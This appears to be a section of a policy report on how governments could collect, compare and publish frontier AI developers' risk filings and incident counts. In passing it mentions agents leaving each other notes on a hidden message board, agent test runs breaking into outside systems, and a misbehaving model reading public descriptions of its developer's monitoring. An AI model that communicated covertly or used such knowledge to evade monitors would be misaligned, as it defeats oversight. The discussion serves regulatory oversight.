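| California | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, in no set form | Nobody has to | Developers' release documents and a yearly state report on incidents |
| New York | The same | The same, though the state office can ask for more by rule | The state office, if it chooses | Developers' release documents, and a broader yearly report if the office posts it |
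| Illinois | The same | The same | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | As in New York, plus redacted audit reports |
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Full test results, methods and sample outputs | The AI Office, often with outside evaluators | Summaries where "necessary", and no yearly report |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers in three tiers of size | Quarterly summaries, in a form that officials can set | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Redacted audits and assessments, while the yearly incident report goes to Congress |
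| ARI's plan | Frontier developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training | Quarterly figures on automated research | Government examiners | Developers' risk reports and a yearly total on automated research |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Whatever officials request, possibly including model weights | The Department of Energy, by testing | Whatever Congress releases |
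| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Tests, safeguards and remaining risk for four threats | Its own staff, and METR for some sections | A redacted report every three to six months |
| Britain's AISI | Nobody has to | Access to models, when companies agree | AISI, by testing | Trends, mostly without company names |

The European AI Office gets the most detailed filings in the table, and New York and Illinois will have the broadest yearly reports. A legislature could combine the European filing with the New York report without inventing anything, but it would still have to make the filings comparable, ensure they are truthful and protect the secrets in them.

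### Common headings, scenarios and forms

Companies can answer the same questions in ways that are hard to compare. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme, organisations answer 39 questions about how they manage AI risk and the OECD publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 submissions, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. The scheme had no page limit or fixed format, which helped to attract organisations ranging from cloud providers to firms with fewer than ten employees, but also made their answers hard to compare.

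The OECD (2026) has since released a revised version and invited organisations to update their reports every year. It planned to analyse those that arrived by 1 September 2026. This is a small, voluntary version of the two-step system, and testing a stricter form there would take little effort.

#### Headings

*AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) is an early proposal for a common form. It sorts risks into nine categories: abuse and misuse, compliance, environmental and societal impact, explainability and transparency, fairness and bias, long-term and existential risk, performance and robustness, privacy, and security. A profile opens with a summary and a description of the system. A table then shows which of the nine risks apply and whether the developer has a safeguard against each. The profile ends with test results and a list of the laws and standards the system meets.

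Sherman and Eisenberg filled in the form for five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, using only public information. They note that an outsider is less likely than the developer to leave out embarrassing facts, but knows less about the system. They also admit that choosing which scenarios to include is largely subjective.

The yes-or-no table would work badly in a public risk report, though it is easy to read and a company buying software might find it useful. Help with a biological weapon and help with a fake celebrity video both count as "abuse and misuse", so the agency could report only that every developer had ticked the box. Counting ticks would also give an unlikely harm the same weight as one that happens every day. Scores could fix that, but Sherman and Eisenberg warn that without data on actual harm, a score mostly reflects the opinions of whoever chose the weights.

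More recent work uses narrower headings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks, including the probability of a catastrophic outcome from each. A list like this lets an agency record a figure for each risk and see where developers disagree.

For risks from internal use, Delaney and colleagues suggest organising the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. A developer would explain whether a model is able to do serious damage unnoticed, whether it is inclined to, and whether it would get the chance. The developer would also answer these questions about its own employees. This has a practical advantage over a list of harms, because arguments about means tend to become outdated. A claim that a model isn't good enough at hacking may stop being true within months, and an official who sees that a developer relies on it knows what to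 ask about next time.

#### Scenarios

Developers could still test different things under the same heading. A common scenario, like the recession that the Federal Reserve gives every bank, would fix the attacker, the target and the time allowed. It could also fix how a developer gets from a test result to an estimate of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose this formula for each type of attack:

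expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on small hospitals, 1 per cent succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm becomes $90 million, so the model adds $70 million. The next step adjusts for how people get access to the model. Offering it only to vetted customers might multiply the added harm by 0.2, giving $14 million, whereas publishing the weights could multiply it by more than one.

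However, developers all have to start from the same baseline. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. If two developers had identical models and both expected them to increase cybercrime by 1 per cent, one could report $5 billion of added harm using the first figure and the other $166 million using the second. The regulator should therefore choose the baseline and print it on the form.

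The formula isn't ready to be used for deciding whether a company may release a model. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs for cyberattacks illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number. For biology, developers should probably file the raw test results and leave the expected-harm box empty until someone has a defensible way to estimate it.

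#### Forms

Small differences in method can change what a test appears to show. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question. Its o3 model scored 59 per cent, the same as its older o1 model, which suggested no progress. The test's creators later ran a harder version in which the model had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent.

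A standard form would have made the difference in method obvious. Reed and colleagues checked model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against such a standard, the checklist of 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one company, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. No company met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question and describing in full how testers got the model to perform at its best.

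For the invented test in which novices break into a replica network, a completed form might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Novices attack the standard replica hospital network in eight hours |
| Model version and safeguards | Newest internal version, safeguards off |
| Successes with the model | 7 of 10 |
| Successes without the model | 1 of 10 |
| Successes with last year's model | 4 of 10 |
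| Differences from the standard method | None |
| Result that would have changed the company's conclusion | 5 or more successes |
| Who else has run the test | Nobody |
| Anything else officials should know | One tester found an unplanned route into the network |

The form takes a few minutes to read and is much harder to soften than a paragraph. In this case it also shows that the company exceeded its own limit.

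Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, and five in ten with a rate from about 19 to 81 per cent, so ten attempts are too small a sample for ranking two developers. With 70 and 50 successes in 100 attempts, the ranges would be roughly 60 to 79 per cent and 40 to 60 per cent, and the difference would probably be real.

The last row matters because fixed questions cover only the dangers someone anticipated. No sensible form written in 2025 would have included a question about agents leaving each other notes on a hidden message board. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how to balance set categories with open-ended description as an unsolved question for incident reports. A form that combines numbers for comparison with a compulsory free-text box for anything unexpected seems a reasonable start.

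Several pieces of a common form already exist. The European Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents involving the most capable models, which MLex (2025) reproduced, and METR (2025) offers a free fill-in template for a safety framework modelled on the European code. Outsiders can also impose a common structure after companies have written their documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. These scores cover only what companies promise to do, and outside graders can't recover test results that a company didn't write down.

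### Incidents per use

The number of serious incidents can rise from one year to the next while the rate per use falls. For example, if incidents rose from 12 to 30 while use of the models grew from one million to five million uses, the rate fell by half, from 12 incidents per million uses to 6.

The report should include both the number of incidents and the rate. The number matters because the 18 extra incidents harmed people, even though the rate fell. The rate is better evidence of whether the models and their safeguards improved.

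*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw incident count depends on the rate of harm, the amount of use and the share of incidents that are reported. Changes in the share reported can mislead as badly as changes in use. If developers reported a fifth of their incidents in the first year and half in the second, 60 actual incidents each year would produce 12 reports and then 30, and the apparent rise would come entirely from better reporting.

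To avoid such confusion, they would have an analyst fill in this question before counting anything: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the break-ins of 2026, the question might be, "Among test runs in which an agent had hacking tools, how many reached an outside organisation's systems per year?" Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 is close to an answer for one company.

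The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. In the example above, use could have grown fivefold because twice as many people each gave the models two and a half times as many tasks. Incidents per task would have halved, but incidents per person would have risen by a quarter. An agency should therefore choose its denominator before it sees the data and keep it for several years. If developers can choose, they will presumably pick a denominator that makes their incident rate fall.

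The amount of use is often uncertain too. Suppose the incident counts are exact, but each year's figure for use could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, with unrelated errors. The best estimate is still that the rate halved, but the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about four-fifths to a rise of about a third. If the agency makes the same error every year, for example by always missing one company's customers, much of it cancels out of the trend. That is a good reason to keep the same method each year, or at least to publish the figure from the old method beside the new one when the method changes.

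Developers have most of the necessary data. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office met signatories of the European code in July 2026 and presented ways for risk assessments to use information about how people use released models. Without such data, researchers have to work from news reports. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, although the number of matching entries rose only from two to twelve. The increase probably came from an entry based on OpenAI's own statement about its users, so a single company disclosure may have added far more cases than all the news reports combined.

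Late discovery also distorts counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts a method from epidemiology that uses past delays to estimate how many recent cases haven't been reported yet. If only half of incidents normally reach the agency by its deadline, ten reports suggest about 20 incidents. A report covering the year to the end of June 2026 would have needed this correction, because two of the three break-ins had happened by then but none was known. With so few cases, the estimate would be rough, and the agency should also correct the previous year's count.

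### Adding up five developers' risks

A public report might also combine developers' own estimates of catastrophic risk. Suppose five developers put their yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. Publishing the mean, 0.76 per cent, as the risk from the industry would be a mistake, because it is the average risk per developer and the public is exposed to all five.

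We can imagine 1,000 equally likely versions of next year. Developer A contributes to a catastrophe in one of them, B in two, C in five, D in ten and E in 20. The chance of at least one catastrophe is highest if no two developers contribute in the same version, which gives 38 versions with a catastrophe, or 3.8 per cent. It is lowest if the versions for A, B, C and D all fall within E's 20, which gives 2 per cent.

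If the risks are independent, the way to combine them is to multiply the developers' chances of *not* contributing:

0.999 × 0.998 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.9625

The remaining probability, about 3.75 per cent, is the chance of at least one catastrophe. It is close to the maximum because small independent risks rarely coincide.

Real risks probably overlap more than that. Developers use similar training methods, so the same hidden flaw could appear in several models, and criminals might use two companies' models in one attack. More overlap means fewer bad years but possibly worse ones, since more developers contribute to the same disaster. Risks could also overlap less, because if one developer caused a catastrophe, governments might shut down the others before they caused another. An agency that doesn't know which effect is stronger should publish the range of 2 to 3.8 per cent.

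The mean can fall even when the total risk rises. If a sixth developer joins with a risk of 0.1 per cent, the mean falls from 0.76 to 0.65 per cent, while the independent total rises from 3.75 to about 3.85 per cent. If the government published only the mean, the public would wrongly conclude that AI had become safer.

The same mistake is possible with dates. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes an earlier meeting about the European code, where participants discussed combining companies' forecasts of when models will reach more dangerous levels into an industry view. If five companies expected to reach a level in 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2031, the average would be the middle of 2028, but anyone preparing a hospital's defences needs the earliest date, 2027.

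#### Estimating alike

This arithmetic is valid only if the five developers mean the same thing by their numbers. Suppose E has the same risks as B, but its staff are more pessimistic and would have written 0.2 per cent instead of 2 if they had used B's method. The possible range for the industry would then be 1 to 2 per cent. Changing one company's method would have roughly halved the answer, an effect about as large as the whole uncertainty over how the risks overlap.

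They would also have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, since an event with 50 deaths is far more likely than one with a million. They would need to use the same period too, because a steady risk of 3.75 per cent a year comes to about 17 per cent over five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance over five years as intolerable, so the same estimate could look acceptable or intolerable depending on the period reported.

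Even careful estimates may be badly wrong. The experts in that study agreed with forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten, which the study describes as broadly consistent. If all five developers' estimates were wrong by that factor, the corrected independent total would be about 0.4 per cent if they were all too high, or about 34 per cent if they were all too low.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a useful standard for thresholds: different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. An agency could apply this standard to probabilities before publishing any, by having two teams independently estimate the risk from the same filing. If their estimates were as far apart as 0.1 per cent and 2 per cent, which is likely for the next few years, the agency should publish the test results without an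 overall probability.

### Anonymity among a handful of companies

Most of the American laws and bills require officials to anonymise at least part of what they publish. This works for hospitals or factories because there are thousands of them, but it fails when only two developers file in a category. If the report gives a total of 14 loss-of-control incidents from two companies, the one that had five can work out that its rival had nine. Publishing an average instead doesn't help, because the company can double it to get the total.

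If one of the two companies has published its own figure, the public can do the same calculation and work out its competitor's figure, even if the competitor has kept it private.

Statistical agencies commonly withhold a figure unless at least three organisations contributed to it. With three filers, each can work out only the combined figure for the other two, although two of them could still work out the third's by sharing their numbers. In AI, this rule would leave many figures unpublished. Officials could also publish broad bands, such as "10 to 20 incidents", but if only two companies filed, one with five incidents would still know that its rival had between five and 15. Broad bands would also make trends hard to see.

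Giving up anonymity for some of the information would be more honest. The agency could print each company's name beside facts such as whether it monitors its hacking tests, whether an outsider tested its newest model, and how many novices got into the standard network. Customers and journalists could use these facts as they use the factory data in the Toxics Release Inventory. But criminals would also learn whose safeguards were weakest, and companies might fill in the form less frankly.

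Delayed release solves part of that problem. If a safeguard fails within ten minutes of testing, the agency could withhold the result until the company has fixed the flaw, up to a limit of perhaps 90 days, and then publish it with the company's name. The limit gives the company a deadline. But after a delay of a year or more, most results would be out of date. Some information never becomes safe to publish, because a recipe for a pathogen still works after the model that wrote it is retired.

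Such material belongs in a confidential annex. Officials can read the whole annex and use it to decide what to inspect, but outsiders can't check whether it supports the public conclusion. Outsiders had this problem when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence on automated research. The agency should therefore move as little as possible into the annex. In the invented cyber test, only the attack method would need to go there.

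Delaney and colleagues also caution that a misbehaving AI system might read a public description of how its developer monitors it. A developer can try to keep the document out of a model's training data, but a model with internet access could still find it.

Some governments and companies already accept the idea of a public record. On 9 November 2026, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a French appeal to put non-sensitive test results in a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The announcement included no timetable or penalties.

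### Making honesty cheaper

A regulator can try to get honest filings by punishing false ones, by sending in auditors, or by protecting companies that admit to problems. Most plans combine some of these methods, which requires care because each can weaken another.

Suppose a developer finds that its best model lets novices break into a hospital network, and that reporting this would cost $20 million in delayed sales and extra safeguards. A company that cared only about money would hide the result if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught was less than $20 million.

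| | Chance of being caught | Cost of reporting | Fine needed to make honesty cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 10 per cent | $20 million | More than $200 million |
| With yearly audits | 50 per cent | $20 million | More than $40 million |
| With audits and protection for candid filers | 50 per cent | $5 million | More than $10 million |

These numbers are invented. Companies also care about their reputations and employ people with consciences. Still, California's largest fine, $1 million, would be too small in every row.

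A heavier fine for false statements gives companies more reason to avoid running a test, or to write something too vague to be false, as many do in their annual reports to investors. Legislators can address both problems by requiring a short list of tests and a form with numbers to fill in, so that leaving a box empty is itself a violation.

Audits make lying riskier, but they can also discourage staff from writing things down. An engineer who knows that an auditor will read every message may raise a concern in person instead. Requiring developers to keep the raw logs of mandatory tests would limit this loss of evidence, because software produces those logs automatically.

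Someone also has to check the verifiers' work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate in practice. The threat of revocation is a good deterrent where failures are frequent. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could approve bad safeguards for ten years and still appear to have an excellent record. Officials would have to repeat a sample of its tests to find out sooner.

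Legal protection makes candid reporting less risky for developers, but it makes the public less safe if a developer can report a dangerous flaw, leave it unfixed and then cite the report when victims sue. The law should protect the act of reporting without excusing the flaw. Under this rule, officials couldn't fine a company just for admitting a flaw, but they could order it to fix the flaw, and anyone harmed could still sue. Companies will want more protection than this, and some will file vague reports because they don't get it.

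Some rules that take little effort would help without making these tools conflict. Delaney and colleagues want each report to include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion. Developers could also state before a test what result would change their minds. Reed and colleagues found no company that had done so in concrete terms. If a company has promised to add safeguards after five successes on a test, it can't easily argue after seven that the result is acceptable without them.

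Victims of attacks are another source of information that developers don't control. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. In November 2026 President Trump's AI task force discussed how to let banks, energy companies and other critical services report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A 2015 law that protects some sharing of cyber information was due to expire in December. If victims report attacks, an agency can compare their accounts with the developers' filings, much as researchers compared factories' figures with readings from air monitors.

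Six companies that signed a voluntary AI accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and aimed to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The milestones the White House announced don't include sending the auditor's findings to the government. The audits may make the companies more careful, but they won't provide material for a yearly report.

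### Staff, duplicate filings and stolen secrets

Reading the filings is the smaller part of a regulator's work. Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long. If five developers each filed a report of that length every quarter, officials would receive 3,720 pages a year, which one person reading 30 pages each working day could finish in about 25 weeks. Repeating the tests would take far more people, with skills that AI companies pay very well for.

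New York makes developers pay for the office, which solves the funding problem if the legislature lets the office match industry salaries. Private verifiers could do more of the testing, but an agency that relies on them entirely will lose the ability to judge their work. The most practical saving is to ask for less when little has changed. Delaney and colleagues would let a routine quarterly report largely repeat the previous argument and cite recent tests, but would require an update within 14 days when a new model or an unexpected incident undermines that argument. Officials could then spend most of their time on the two or three filings a year that matter most.

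A developer that operates in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union will soon have to report to all four. Writing four versions wastes time, and differences between the versions could confuse officials or hide information from them. Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide so that one report on internal use could satisfy California, New York and the European code. Congress could go further and replace the state filings with a federal one, as the FRONTIER Act would, but if the federal filing were weak, there would be no state filings to make up for it.

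A shared core report with a short supplement for each government seems better. The core would hold the test results and safeguards, which are the same in every jurisdiction, and the supplement would cover local definitions, such as California's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. Regulators would first have to agree on the core, which would probably be fairly slow. Until then, a government could at least accept another's form when both governments require the same facts.

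Duplicate filings also increase the risk of theft. If each holder of a file has a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, a company that keeps its own copy and files with three agencies raises the risk from 1 per cent to about 3.9 per cent. A thief who gets into an agency can take every developer's secrets at once.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) explains that Article 78 of the AI Act requires whoever receives the information to keep it confidential and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirement is necessary, but it is hard to enforce against a government department after it has lost the information.

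Leaving the most dangerous material with developers is safer than having the agency hold it. The European code already does this for some technical documentation, which developers store securely for at least ten years and hand over on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. A regulator could likewise leave attack methods and security details with the company and send staff to read them there. The staff would need the right to take notes, which Illinois lets developers deny to auditors.

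Officials can't easily compare five developers' files when each is locked in a different building, so the agency should keep the completed forms. It needs the numbers to write its report, and they are of little use to a thief. Model weights should stay with the developer in nearly every case. Officials who want to test a model can usually do so through a secure connection, which avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen.
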